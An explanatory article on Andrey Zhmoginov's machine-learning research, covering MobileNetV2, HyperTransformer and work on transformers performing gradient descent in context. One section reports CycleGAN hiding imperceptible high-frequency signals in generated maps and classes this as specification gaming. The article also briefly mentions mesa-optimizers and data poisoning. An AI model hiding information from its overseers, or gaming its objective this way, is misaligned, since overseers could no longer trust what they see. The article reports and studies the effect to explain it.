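# Andrey Zhmoginov's research on transformers that learn in context by gradient descent

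## Andrey Zhmoginov's career and the background to the research

Andrey Zhmoginov is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind who trained as a plasma physicist. He led the 2022 HyperTransformer paper, about one neural network that generates the weights of another, and was the sixth of seven authors, with Johannes von Oswald first, on a 2023 paper about in-context learning. That paper, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, describes small networks that carry out something close to a training algorithm while they read a few worked examples. It calls these networks "mesa-optimizers", a term from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer with its own objective, and alignment researchers have argued over whether the term fits these networks.

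### From plasma physics to Google

Zhmoginov first worked in research as a student in Nizhny Novgorod, Russia, on a joint project of Intel and the city's university from 2001 to 2003. From 2005 to 2011, Zhmoginov was a graduate student at Princeton under the plasma physicist Nathaniel Fisch. Several of the Princeton papers deal with alpha channeling, a proposal to use waves to draw energy out of the fast helium nuclei that fusion reactions produce. From 2012 to 2015, Zhmoginov was a postdoctoral scholar in Jonathan Wurtele's group at Berkeley and contributed to papers by ALPHA, a collaboration at CERN that traps antihydrogen, the antimatter counterpart of hydrogen. One of these papers, published in *Nature* in 2016, set a tighter limit on any electric charge that antihydrogen might carry. The researchers jolted the trapped atoms with changing electric fields, which would eventually have driven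 out an atom with even a slight charge.

Zhmoginov moved to Google Research in 2015 and to Google DeepMind in 2024. Zhmoginov's own *Full List of Publications*, which ends in 2024, has 21 physics papers and 20 machine-learning papers. One of the physics papers, on compressing electron plasmas, came out in 2023, eight years after the move to Google. The best known of the machine-learning papers is probably MobileNetV2 (2018), a compact image-recognition network for phones. Mark Sandler, a Google colleague, co-wrote 18 of the 20 machine-learning papers, but not the 2023 paper with von Oswald. A separate bibliography, *Andrey Zhmoginov*, lists at least 27 computer-science papers up to 2025. The most recent are largely about compressing long inputs and adapting transformers to their context.

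### The basic concepts

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The smallest network has one weight, w, and predicts y by multiplying w by x. Suppose there is one training example, x = 2 with y = 6, and w starts at 1. The network predicts 2, an error of 4. A loss function turns the error into a number for training to reduce. A common choice is half the squared error, which is 8 here.

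Gradient descent (GD) improves a model by repeatedly changing its weights a little in the direction that most reduces its error. For example, suppose a model with one weight, w, predicts y as wx, and its loss is ½(wx − y)². If w starts at 1 and the training example is x = 2, y = 6, the loss is 8. The gradient is the slope of the loss as w varies, which is (wx − y) × x, or −4 × 2 = −8 at the start. GD multiplies the gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from w. With a learning rate of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 1.8 and the loss falls to 2.88. A second step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 1.04, and further steps bring w closer to 3. Large networks have billions of weights, but each step works the same way. After training, each run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass, and the weights do not change during it.

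A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads its input as a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers representing an item such as a word. Its self-attention layer updates each token with a weighted sum of information from the other tokens. The layer multiplies every token by matrices of trained weights to get three more lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It then multiplies one token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a similarity score. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive shares that sum to one, and the layer multiplies each value by its share and adds up the results.

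In the two-word input "river bank", the query of "bank" might score 2 against "river" and 0 against "bank" itself. Softmax converts these into shares of about 0.88 and 0.12. The token for "bank" therefore takes in information mostly from "river", and later layers can process it as the edge of a river rather than a place to keep money. Linear self-attention omits softmax and uses the raw scores, 2 and 0. Theorists often start with this version because the mathematics is much easier.

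Few-shot learning means learning a new task from a handful of labelled examples, called the support set, whereas ordinary training needs a great many. In a typical test, the support set has one photograph of each of five bird species that were absent from the training data, and the system must identify which of the five appears in another photograph.

Five photographs are far too few to train a large network from scratch, so few-shot systems commonly rely on meta-learning, which means training on many tasks so that the system learns how to learn a new one quickly. For example, if every task for the one-weight network consists of multiplying by some number between 2 and 4, training across many such tasks can arrive at w = 3 as a good starting point, and a step or two of GD will do for whichever multiplier comes next. Meta-learning can also find the rule for changing the weights, as in *Meta-Learning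 Bidirectional Update Rules*, a 2021 paper that Zhmoginov co-wrote.

In-context learning is getting better at a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) gives the usual formal set-up, in which the input holds n example pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and a query x whose label y is unknown. If the pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the query is 4, the right answer is 12, because each label is 3 times its x. A network that answers correctly for any multiplier has somehow extracted the 3 from the examples in one forward pass, with its weights fixed, whereas gradient descent took many steps to find the multiplier in the one-weight case. In another version of the task, the network must output the multiplier itself, 3 instead of 12.

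Engineers used in-context learning long before anyone could explain it. The abstract of the 2023 paper, reproduced on Google's *Andrey Zhmoginov* page, describes the reasons transformers learn in context as "mostly an intuition". It proposes that training a transformer to predict the next item in a sequence is closely related to meta-learning by gradient descent. If that is right, ordinary training can build a learning procedure that nobody designed into a network.

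### The hidden signal in CycleGAN

Some years earlier, Zhmoginov had worked on a simpler case of a mechanism that nobody had designed. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler studied a method for turning images of one kind into images of another. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, such as an ordinary picture.

CycleGAN trains two networks together. In this experiment the first, F, turned aerial photographs into street maps, and the second, G, turned maps into aerial photographs. The training data were about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, and the method does not need to know which map belongs to which photograph. Discriminator networks learn to tell generated images from real ones, and F and G train to fool them, so the maps have to look like real maps. A "cyclic consistency" loss also penalizes differences between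 a photograph x and GFx, the photograph produced by applying F and then G, and does the same for maps. The designers hoped that F would therefore have to represent the photograph's content meaningfully in the map, for example by showing roads as roads.

The reconstructions included details that were not visible in the generated maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the same area as plain gray, yet the dots reappeared in the right places in the reconstruction. Chu and colleagues saw this with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other datasets too. A map without hidden information could not allow this, because many photographs, with different roof colors and trees, correspond to the same map. When the researchers raised the contrast of the generated map with an image-processing technique, fine variation appeared in regions that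 look blank to the eye.

To test whether that variation was harmless texture, they added random noise to generated maps and measured how much the reconstructed photograph changed, averaging over 50 photographs. The change came close to its maximum once the noise reached an amplitude of about 3/256, or three brightness levels out of the 256 in a standard image file, which is too faint to see. Such faint noise should hardly have mattered if G used only the visible roads and blocks. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail to save space, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, spread over neighboring pixels, had little effect. G therefore depended on a faint, high-frequency signal, one that varies from pixel to pixel, and was fairly insensitive to changes at the scale on which a person reads a map.

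Another test gave some idea of how the code works. The researchers pasted a tree into a grass field in the photograph, in two different places, and recorded how each edit altered the generated map. The alterations spread far beyond the spot where the tree stood. When the researchers added both alterations to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees and no odd artifacts, so the signals roughly add for small changes. Adding the same alteration to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree. These results fall well short of a full decoding, but the noise and JPEG results are still strong evidence because the researchers disturbed the signal and saw the reconstruction fail.

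Chu and colleagues base their explanation on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny alterations that produce a drastically wrong output. For almost any map, they could find an imperceptible change that made G output a photograph of their choice. They found it by gradient descent, minimizing the distance between G's output and the chosen photograph. The cyclic consistency loss has much the same form, with F producing the altered map, so training F amounts to a continual adversarial attack on G. Because G trains on the same loss, it becomes easier to attack. Their measurements support this, since the change needed to make G output a convincing photograph shrank as training went on.

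Gradient descent is enough to explain the code, without anyone programming it or either network intending to deceive. A faint signal reduced one part of the loss without raising the other, so gradient descent moved the weights toward it. The paper, presented at a workshop called "Machine Deception", ends by warning that "caution is necessary when designing loss functions that involve compositions of neural networks", since one component may exploit another's vulnerability to adversarial examples. It names generative adversarial networks and perceptual losses as two common families of methods open to the problem, and suggests giving the map an extra channel to carry the surplus information openly. *StegoGAN* (2024) describes the effect as known behavior of CycleGAN-based methods and uses it to keep spurious features out of translated images.

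AI safety researchers classify the CycleGAN case as specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Victoria Krakovna started a public list of examples in 2018, and it had grown to about 60 by April 2020. A copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes "CycleGAN steganography" and credits Chu and colleagues. Another entry describes a robot arm that was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table but moved the table instead. The robot could have completed its task as intended by pushing the block, but CycleGAN could meet the target set by its cyclic consistency loss only by hiding information in the map, because the dots on the roof could not be recovered from an ordinary map.

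The paper is a limited precedent for the mesa-optimization claim. It shows that training can produce a working mechanism that nobody planned and that is invisible in the output. But the mechanism is a code, which does not search for or improve anything. Determining whether training also produces optimizers requires separate evidence.

### Later work and public statements

*Image segmentation via Cellular Automata* (Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues, 2020) describes a grid of simple cells, one per pixel, trained to label photographs of cats and dogs. Its co-authors included Alexander Mordvintsev and Ettore Randazzo, who later worked with Zhmoginov on the 2023 paper. Each cell's state is a list of 48 numbers. At every step, a small neural network, identical for all cells, computes an update from the cell's state, the states of its eight neighbors and the colors of the same nine pixels. A random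 half of the cells then change. No cell has access to the whole picture, so information has to travel from neighbor to neighbor. By about step 10 the animal's outline has emerged, and by step 40 each cell's state yields a label of background, object or boundary for its pixel. The smallest version has fewer than 10,000 weights. In later work by others, *OctreeNCA* (2025) applies such automata to 184-megapixel images on consumer hardware.

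Zhmoginov was third of eight authors on a more recent paper, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025), which again compares learning in the weights with learning in context. The researchers found that training a language model on one surprising fact, such as that people associate joy with the color vermilion, can lead it to call polluted water or human skin vermilion as well. This spillover tends to be stronger the less probable the key word was under the model before training. When they put the same texts into the prompt instead, the link between surprise and spillover was much weaker, which is a reason not to assume that learning in context behaves like gradient descent on the weights in every respect.

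In a passage on safety, the same paper names hallucination, the confident production of falsehoods, as a main obstacle to safe AI. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by five of the same eight researchers, presents a way to erase planted false facts as a defense against data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. Both papers are joint work on particular technical problems, and Zhmoginov appears to have made no personal public statement on AI safety, risk or governance.

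## HyperTransformer: a transformer that writes the weights of a small network

Phones have limited memory and computing power, and Zhmoginov has worked on two ways to make image classifiers that can run on them. MobileNetV2 is an efficient design for a single network that handles every image. HyperTransformer produces a separate small network for each task, using a much larger transformer to generate the weights from a few examples.

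### MobileNetV2

Both methods use convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which store an image as a stack of channels. The first channels are the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A convolutional layer computes new channels by sliding a small window, usually 3×3 pixels, over all the existing channels at once. With 64 input and 64 output channels, such a layer has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights.

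In *MobileNets*, Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017) built their network from a smaller substitute, the depthwise separable convolution, which works in two steps. The first step applies one 3×3 filter to each channel separately, which takes 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. The second mixes the channels at each pixel, which takes another 64 × 64 = 4,096. The total is 4,672, about an eighth of the original number. On ImageNet, a standard test of photograph recognition, the substitution lowered accuracy only from 71.7% to 70.6%.

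*MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018), on which Zhmoginov was fourth of five authors, kept these convolutions and rearranged the layers around them. Each block takes a thin stack of channels, expands it about sixfold, filters the expanded stack and compresses it again. Shortcuts, which add a block's input to its output, make deep networks easier to train. They had usually connected the wide parts of a network, but in MobileNetV2 they connect the thin parts. This arrangement, named "inverted residuals" in the paper, needs less memory.

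The compression step also omits the usual nonlinear function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so erases the difference between −1 and −5. A wide layer can preserve that difference in another channel, but a thin one may lose it permanently, so MobileNetV2 uses "linear bottlenecks", which are thin layers without ReLU. The network reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet with 3.4 million weights and took 75 milliseconds per image on a Google Pixel 1 phone. The first MobileNet needed 4.2 million weights and 113 milliseconds to reach 70.6%.

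### How HyperTransformer generates a classifier

A single small network, however efficient, has to divide its few weights among all the classes it might have to recognize. *HyperTransformer* (Zhmoginov, Sandler and Vladymyrov, 2022) avoids this by storing general knowledge in a large transformer and solving each task with a small CNN. For the five bird species in the earlier example, the transformer reads the five labelled photographs once and outputs the weights of a CNN that can tell those species apart. After that, only the CNN has to run. This saves computation as long as tasks change rarely, because every new task requires another run of the transformer.

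A network that outputs another network's weights is a hypernetwork. As *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) explains, nobody shows a hypernetwork the correct weights during training. The generated network attempts the task, and its loss serves to adjust the hypernetwork. HyperTransformer generates a CNN one layer at a time:

1. A small feature extractor turns each support image into an *image embedding*, a list of numbers (32 in the main experiments) that summarizes the whole picture.
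2. Another extractor produces an *activation embedding*, which summarizes what the layer under construction will receive for that image. For the first layer, this is the image itself. For later layers, it is the output of the layers before.
3. A *label code* marks the image's class. The codes have no meaning of their own, such as "heron", and serve only to distinguish class 1 from class 2 and so on. The two embeddings and the label code together form one token.
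4. *Placeholder tokens* join the sequence, one for each slice of the weights to be generated. A 3×3 layer with eight input and eight output channels needs eight placeholders, each for 72 weights. The transformer processes the whole sequence, and its outputs at the placeholders are the layer's weights.
5. The support images pass through the new layer, which gives the activations for the next one, and a separate transformer generates that layer in the same way.

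During training, the finished CNN classifies a query set of further images from the same classes. The loss is high when the CNN gives the correct class a low probability, and gradient descent adjusts the transformers, feature extractors, label codes and placeholders to reduce this loss. For a new task, the transformers' weights stay fixed and no gradient descent takes place. HyperTransformer therefore learns the task in context, but it outputs a network that can classify new images, not the classifications themselves.

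The best-known alternative, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), adapts a shared starting point by gradient descent. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, begin with weights θ and take a step for each training task i:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here Lᵢ is the task's loss, ∇Lᵢ its gradient and α the learning rate. MAML then tests each θᵢ′ on new examples from its task and adjusts θ to reduce the total loss. Since θᵢ′ contains a gradient, this adjustment requires the gradient of a gradient, which HyperTransformer avoids. HyperTransformer can also store more of what it learns across tasks, because MAML must fit all of this into θ, which is only as large as the small network.

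### A gradient step inside self-attention

One reason Zhmoginov and colleagues chose a transformer is that self-attention can reproduce a simple form of the MAML step. They derive this for the last layer of a classifier, which takes an image's embedding e, a list of numbers from the earlier layers, and computes a score for each class. To score class i, the layer multiplies each entry eⱼ by a weight Wᵢⱼ, sums the products and adds a constant bᵢ. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

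Suppose the starting weights are the same for every class, which is natural if any class is equally likely to have any label. Each of the |C| classes then gets a probability of 1/|C|. To a first approximation, small changes in the earlier layers affect all the scores equally, so only changes in the last layer can separate the classes.

The slope of the loss with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability minus the correct value yᵢ, which is 1 for the image's own class and 0 for the others. Multiplying this by eⱼ gives the slope with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so one step with learning rate γ, averaged over n support images, changes the weight by

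δWᵢⱼ = (γ/n) Σₘ (yᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ − 1/|C|) eⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾

where m runs over the images. The constant bᵢ changes by the same sum without eⱼ, which is zero if every class has the same number of images.

If two classes have one image each, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and γ = 2, then γ/n is 1 and 1/|C| is ½. The first class's weights change by ½ × (1, 0) − ½ × (0, 1) = (0.5, −0.5), and the second class's by (−0.5, 0.5). For a new image with the embedding (0.9, 0.2), these changes raise the first class's score by 0.35 and lower the second's by 0.35. Softmax gives the first class a probability of about 67%, up from 50% before the step.

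Self-attention can produce the same numbers because the formula consists of averages. When every class has the same number of images, the formula equals γ/|C| times the difference between the average embedding of class i and the average embedding of all the images. In the construction, the placeholder for class i has a query that matches only that class's label code. Softmax then gives nearly all the shares to that class's images, and the layer outputs their average embedding, which is (1, 0) for the first class in the example. A second attention head (another set of query, key and value matrices used in parallel) gives every image an equal share and outputs the overall average, (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting this from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), as before.

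This is a weight construction, a set of weights chosen by hand to prove that a network can carry out a given algorithm. It proves that attention can take one gradient step on the last layer, but training might lead to something else. In the trained models that Zhmoginov and colleagues inspected, the placeholder for a class instead drew on the images of all the *other* classes. They hypothesize that the transformer averages those images and reverses the sign, but call for a more careful analysis. This method would be reasonable because, if all the embeddings average to zero, the reversed average of the other classes points in the same direction as the class's own average. The 2023 paper with von Oswald has a similar construction for linear regression and goes further by comparing it with trained networks.

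Vladymyrov and Zhmoginov (2023) repeat the derivation in *Continual HyperTransformer* and connect it with an older few-shot method. That method averages the embeddings of each class's examples to get a "prototype", then assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. One gradient step from a neutral start amounts to comparing the new image with such prototypes, so a transformer that appears to take a gradient step here could equally well be described as averaging embeddings and comparing the new image with the averages.

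### Results

The main comparison was with MAML++, an improved version of MAML from *How to train your MAML* (2018). The test used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each task had 20 unfamiliar characters with one example of each (the "1-shot" setting), so guessing would give 5%. Accuracy depended heavily on the size of the CNN:

| Channels per layer | HyperTransformer | MAML++ |
|---|---|---|
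| 8 | 87.2% | 81.4% |
| 16 | 93.7% | 88.6% |
| 32 | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| 48 | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 97.7% |

HyperTransformer had a clear advantage when the CNN had 8 or 16 channels, no advantage with 32 or 48, and a disadvantage with 64. On tieredImageNet, a collection of photographs, it scored 49.1% with 8 channels, against 44.1% for RFS, which trains one fixed embedding for all tasks. With 64 channels it scored 56.3%, against 56.8% for RFS.

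Zhmoginov and colleagues attribute the advantage to the transformer's extra capacity, which matters less once the CNN is large enough to hold a good general-purpose embedding. A later experiment supports the idea that sharing weights between tasks hurts the performance of very small networks. In *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, Fehr and Torr (2026) tested networks on 14 kinds of puzzle, each with a rule that transforms a row of colored cells. Networks with 2,400 weights averaged 98.9% when each learned a single rule. One network of the same size that learned all 14 rules reached 74.0%, even though it received the name of the rule. Larger networks closed the gap.

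In all the comparisons above, HyperTransformer generated only the last layer of the CNN, while the other layers were the same for every task. Generating convolutional layers as well helped only very small networks. On Omniglot with five examples per character, it raised accuracy from 77.9% to 82.0% with 4 channels, from 90.0% to 90.7% with 6, and from 94.4% to 94.6% with 8. The researchers found no statistically significant benefit from generating more than one convolutional layer. In a two-layer CNN they examined, the generated filters differed by only about 10 to 15% between tasks, so they did mostly the same thing in every task.

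HyperTransformer can also use unlabelled images, which enter the sequence with a code for "unknown" in place of a label code. Zhmoginov and colleagues describe a mechanism that needs two attention layers. In the first, an unlabelled image takes on the label code of the labelled images it resembles. In the second, the placeholder for each class collects every image that now has that class's code, including those that started without a label.

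The results on tieredImageNet fit this mechanism. With one labelled image per class, accuracy was 56.0%. Adding four unlabelled images per class raised it to 56.6% with a one-layer transformer and 59.9% with two layers, while a third layer brought no further gain. The second layer might have helped simply by adding capacity, but the attention maps also support this mechanism. In the first layer of a trained model, unlabelled images attended to labelled ones, and in the second, the placeholders attended to the unlabelled images. This is better evidence of what the trained model does than the gradient-step derivation, although it doesn't fully explain the computation.

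### Later work on generating weights

*Continual HyperTransformer*, which Sandler also co-wrote, deals with tasks that arrive one after another. Networks that train on a new task tend to lose what they learned from earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In the new version, the weights generated for one task replace the blank placeholders for the next. The transformer must then produce weights that work for both, without seeing the earlier images again. After five Omniglot tasks of 20 characters each, the generated CNN identified characters from all five with 69.3% accuracy, against 19.8% for MAML++. MAML++ has no protection against forgetting, so the wide gap is unsurprising. A more informative test used four batches of photographs of the same classes. Processing the batches one at a time gave 68.3% accuracy and processing them together gave 67.9%, a difference within the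 margin of error.

In *Projectable Models*, Zhmoginov, Lee and Sandler (2024) shrink a large, working transformer to fit a task. They presented the method at a 2024 workshop and posted the paper online in June 2025. For each weight matrix W₁ of the large model, they compute a smaller matrix Wₛ = P W₁ Q, where a small network generates P and Q from a description of the task. P combines groups of rows of W₁ into single rows, and Q does the same for columns, in proportions that depend on the task.

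The researchers tested this on models that generate images piece by piece. The large model had 76.7 million weights and the smallest projected one about 1.3 million. On ImageNet, the smallest projected model performed about as well as an ordinary model 2.5 times its size that received the same task description as part of its input. The advantage rose to about fourfold on artificial images whose task descriptions specified the background exactly. The method does not yet work on every existing model, because good results required further training of the large model along with the projections.

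*Contextually Guided Transformers via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zhmoginov, Lee and colleagues, June 2025) combines the generator and the generated model in one transformer. The lower layers summarize the text so far, and the summary determines changes to the weights of the upper layers. Each change is "low-rank", meaning it is the product of two thin matrices. For example, a rank-1 change to a 112-by-112 matrix takes 224 numbers instead of 12,544. At any point one can freeze the summary, remove the earlier text and continue with the resulting specialized model.

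In one experiment, each example showed two three-digit numbers and the result of multiplying each by a hidden number and adding the products. The transformer read two examples, then the researchers froze its summary of them and removed the examples. The specialized model reached 77.5% accuracy on the digits of new answers, close to the 77.7% of an ordinary transformer that could still see the examples. But this required an additional loss that trained the model to work with a frozen summary. Without that loss, the model still learned well from examples in context when its summary could keep changing, but accuracy fell to 15.3% when the summary was frozen, so ordinary training had not taught it to condense the examples into a fixed set of weights.

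Others have since applied weight generation to large language models. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) presents a hypernetwork that reads a document once and generates a low-rank change to a language model's weights, so the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the input. *Internalizer* (2026) extends this to a model with 284 billion weights. When predicting each token of an unfamiliar document from the preceding text, the adapted model was correct 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than the original model. This accuracy measures how well the weights store a text, and the developers have not yet trained and tested the system on practical tasks.

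## How an attention layer can carry out gradient descent

An ordinary transformer doesn't generate a second network as HyperTransformer does, so whatever it learns from the examples must show up in its tokens. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues hypothesize that this learning is gradient descent. They propose that a transformer trained to predict the next item in a sequence learns to reduce a loss defined by the examples in its input, within a single forward pass. They tested this mainly on small transformers without softmax, and expected the results to "only explain a limited part of a complex process".

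### Earlier and parallel work

The test task came from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), who trained a standard 12-layer transformer on random linear functions. Each function turns a list of 20 numbers into one number. After 40 examples of a new function, the model's error was 0.0006, close to that of least squares, the standard method for finding the best-fitting weights exactly. The model saw 32 million functions during training, but answering with the closest of them would have left an error of about 0.2, so memory can't explain the result. The model had evidently learned a general procedure, though the low error alone was not enough to identify it.

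*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared trained transformers with known methods. One-layer models behaved most like a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not very close. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and models with eight or more layers matched least squares itself. The paper also gave a way to set a transformer's weights so that it performs gradient descent, but each step takes several layers, and it was unclear whether training would ever produce such weights.

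The 2023 construction needs only one layer. It builds on *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021), which showed that linear self-attention amounts to writing a small weight matrix and then using it. The layer combines each value with its key to form a matrix, adds up these matrices and applies the total to the query. In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber had proposed networks that write such "fast weights", and hypernetworks are a later version of the idea.

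The 2023 paper does not analyze logistic regression, which predicts class probabilities, but it credits earlier work by Zhmoginov and colleagues with one possible weight construction for it. The paper also suggests studying HyperTransformer further. Because HyperTransformer produces weights instead of changing data, it might be able to compute gradients deep inside the generated network, whereas the paper's own construction trains only a linear model.

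### A gradient step as a change to the data

Suppose a linear model predicts y as Wx and has N examples to learn from. Its loss is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one GD step with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

After the step, the error on example i is (W + ΔW)xᵢ − yᵢ, which equals Wxᵢ − (yᵢ − ΔWxᵢ). So subtracting ΔWxᵢ from each target yᵢ gives the same errors as changing W. This matters because a transformer's weights stay fixed during a forward pass, while its tokens change at every layer.

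If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the right W is 2. Gradient descent starts from W = 0 with a learning rate of 0.2. The errors are −2 and −4, so ΔW = −0.1 × (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) = 1. For the test input 3, the new model predicts 3, halfway to the true answer of 6. In the other version, W stays at 0 and the targets fall from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, the amounts by which the new model's predictions for the two examples fall short.

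### Proposition 1

Proposition 1 states that one linear self-attention layer can make this change to the targets. Each example is a token (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the test input is a token whose y is unknown. The layer updates token j by

eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · qⱼ)

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of example i, qⱼ is the query of token j, and P is a projection matrix that the layer applies to the sum before adding it to the token. In the matrices below, a semicolon separates the rows, I is the identity matrix, which leaves numbers unchanged, and W₀ is the starting weight:

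- The key and query matrices are both (I 0; 0 0). They keep x and erase y, so the similarity score of two tokens is the product of their inputs.
- The value matrix is (0 0; W₀ −I). It puts W₀xᵢ − yᵢ, the starting model's error on example i, in the position of y.
- The projection matrix is (η/N)I, which multiplies everything by the learning rate and divides by the number of examples.

The y of token j therefore changes by (η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · xⱼ), which is −ΔWxⱼ, as required.

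In the example, the test token starts as (3, 0). Its scores with the two examples are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, and the values are −2 and −4. The attention sum is 3 × (−2) + 6 × (−4) = −30, and multiplying by 0.1 gives −3. The token becomes (3, −3), and reversing the sign of its second entry gives 3, the same prediction as before.

The sign is negative because the layer subtracts ΔWx from every token. This leaves the unexplained part of the target in each example token and the negative of the prediction in the test token, which started at zero. A transformer's final output matrix can correct the sign by multiplying by −1. If W₀ is not zero, the test token has to start with −W₀x instead of 0.

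More layers with the same matrices take more steps, each working on the targets that the previous layer left behind:

| Layers | First example | Second example | Test token | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 |
| 3 | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) | (3, −5.25) | 5.25 |

Only the examples supply keys and values here. If the test token also supplied them, the second layer would use its −3 as if it were a real target.

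### What a trained layer does

To test whether training leads to this construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on random tasks with 10 examples each. Every input was a list of 10 numbers between −1 and 1, and every target was a weighted sum of them, with new random weights for each task. They then built a second layer by hand from Proposition 1, searched for its best learning rate and compared the two layers on 10,000 new tasks.

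The trained layer reached the same loss as the constructed one and made nearly the same predictions. The researchers also compared the two layers' sensitivities, meaning how much the prediction shifts when each entry of the test input changes. For a linear model, these are the weights it has learned from the examples. During training, the cosine similarity between the two layers' sensitivities rose almost to 1, the value for vectors that point in the same direction.

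Different algorithms can produce similar predictions, so the researchers also compared the weights. Doubling the product of the key and query matrices and halving the product of the value and projection matrices does not change the output. After the researchers corrected for this difference in scale, the trained matrices looked the same as the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of both sets of weights had the same loss as a layer with either set.

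They also tested inputs up to twice as large as those in the training range. The loss of both layers rose steeply and by the same amount, because a learning rate that suits small inputs overshoots on large ones. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, since many good methods would agree with GD on ordinary inputs but few would fail in the same way. The match depended on variety in training. Layers trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 128 tasks did not align with GD, while those trained on sets of more than about 2,000 aligned almost perfectly.

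### Deeper models and GD++

Stacked layers did better than the construction predicts. A model that applied one trained layer twice had a lower loss than two steps of plain GD, and a model with five separate layers beat five steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could reproduce both with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ)xⱼ

X is the matrix of all the example inputs, XXᵀ measures how widely they spread in each direction, and γ is a small constant. Plain GD is slow when the spread is uneven, because the widest direction limits the learning rate and GD makes little progress along the narrow ones. The transformation turns a spread of λ into λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.1, spreads of 7 and 1 become 0.63 and 0.81, so a single learning rate suits both. One attention head can do this along with the GD step if its value matrix also passes on x and its projection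 matrix multiplies that part by −γ.

For the model that repeats one layer, GD++ needs one learning rate and one γ, and averaging its weights with the trained ones again left the loss unchanged. The evidence is weaker for the five-layer model. The researchers fitted a learning rate and a γ for each layer to match the trained model. The close fit is still informative because these 10 parameters are few compared with the number of weights in five attention layers. But averaging the weights raised the loss, so the evidence that this model runs GD++ comes mostly from its predictions, which matched those of GD++ less closely for inputs far outside the training range.

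GD++ also differs from plain GD more than its name suggests. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that, with suitable settings, it is a second-order method, meaning it uses the loss's curvature as well as its slope. Close to the answer, each step of such a method roughly doubles the number of correct digits, whereas a step of plain GD typically reduces the error by a fixed proportion, such as the half in the example above. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) goes further and argues that transformers learn a second-order method instead of gradient descent.

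### Why training leads to gradient descent

Experiments can show that training finds GD, but not whether GD is the best a linear transformer can do. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved that, on random linear regression tasks with normally distributed inputs, a single layer achieves the lowest possible training loss by taking one step of preconditioned gradient descent. This is GD with a matrix in place of the learning rate, so the step can be longer in some directions than in others.

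When the inputs vary equally in every direction, the matrix reduces to a single learning rate and the optimal layer is the one in Proposition 1, up to scaling. Otherwise, the best step size in a direction with variance λᵢ is

1 / ( ((n + 1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ )

for n examples. With variances of 4 and 1 and ten examples, the step sizes are about 0.20 and 0.63. With very many examples they approach 0.25 and 1, the inverses of the variances. The second term in the formula shortens the steps when examples are few and therefore less reliable. Ahn and colleagues note that other researchers soon proved that training by gradient descent does reach this optimum.

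Their results for deeper models are less complete. For two layers, they restricted the form of the weights and showed that the best weights implement GD with a separate step size for each coordinate. For any number of layers, they found critical points, where the slope of the training loss is essentially zero, that correspond to preconditioned GD. With a looser restriction and inputs that vary equally in all directions, such a point gives exactly GD++. A critical point need not be the best solution, and they proved that there can be several critical points. In their experiments, though, three-layer models converged to the predicted weights with a loss near zero.

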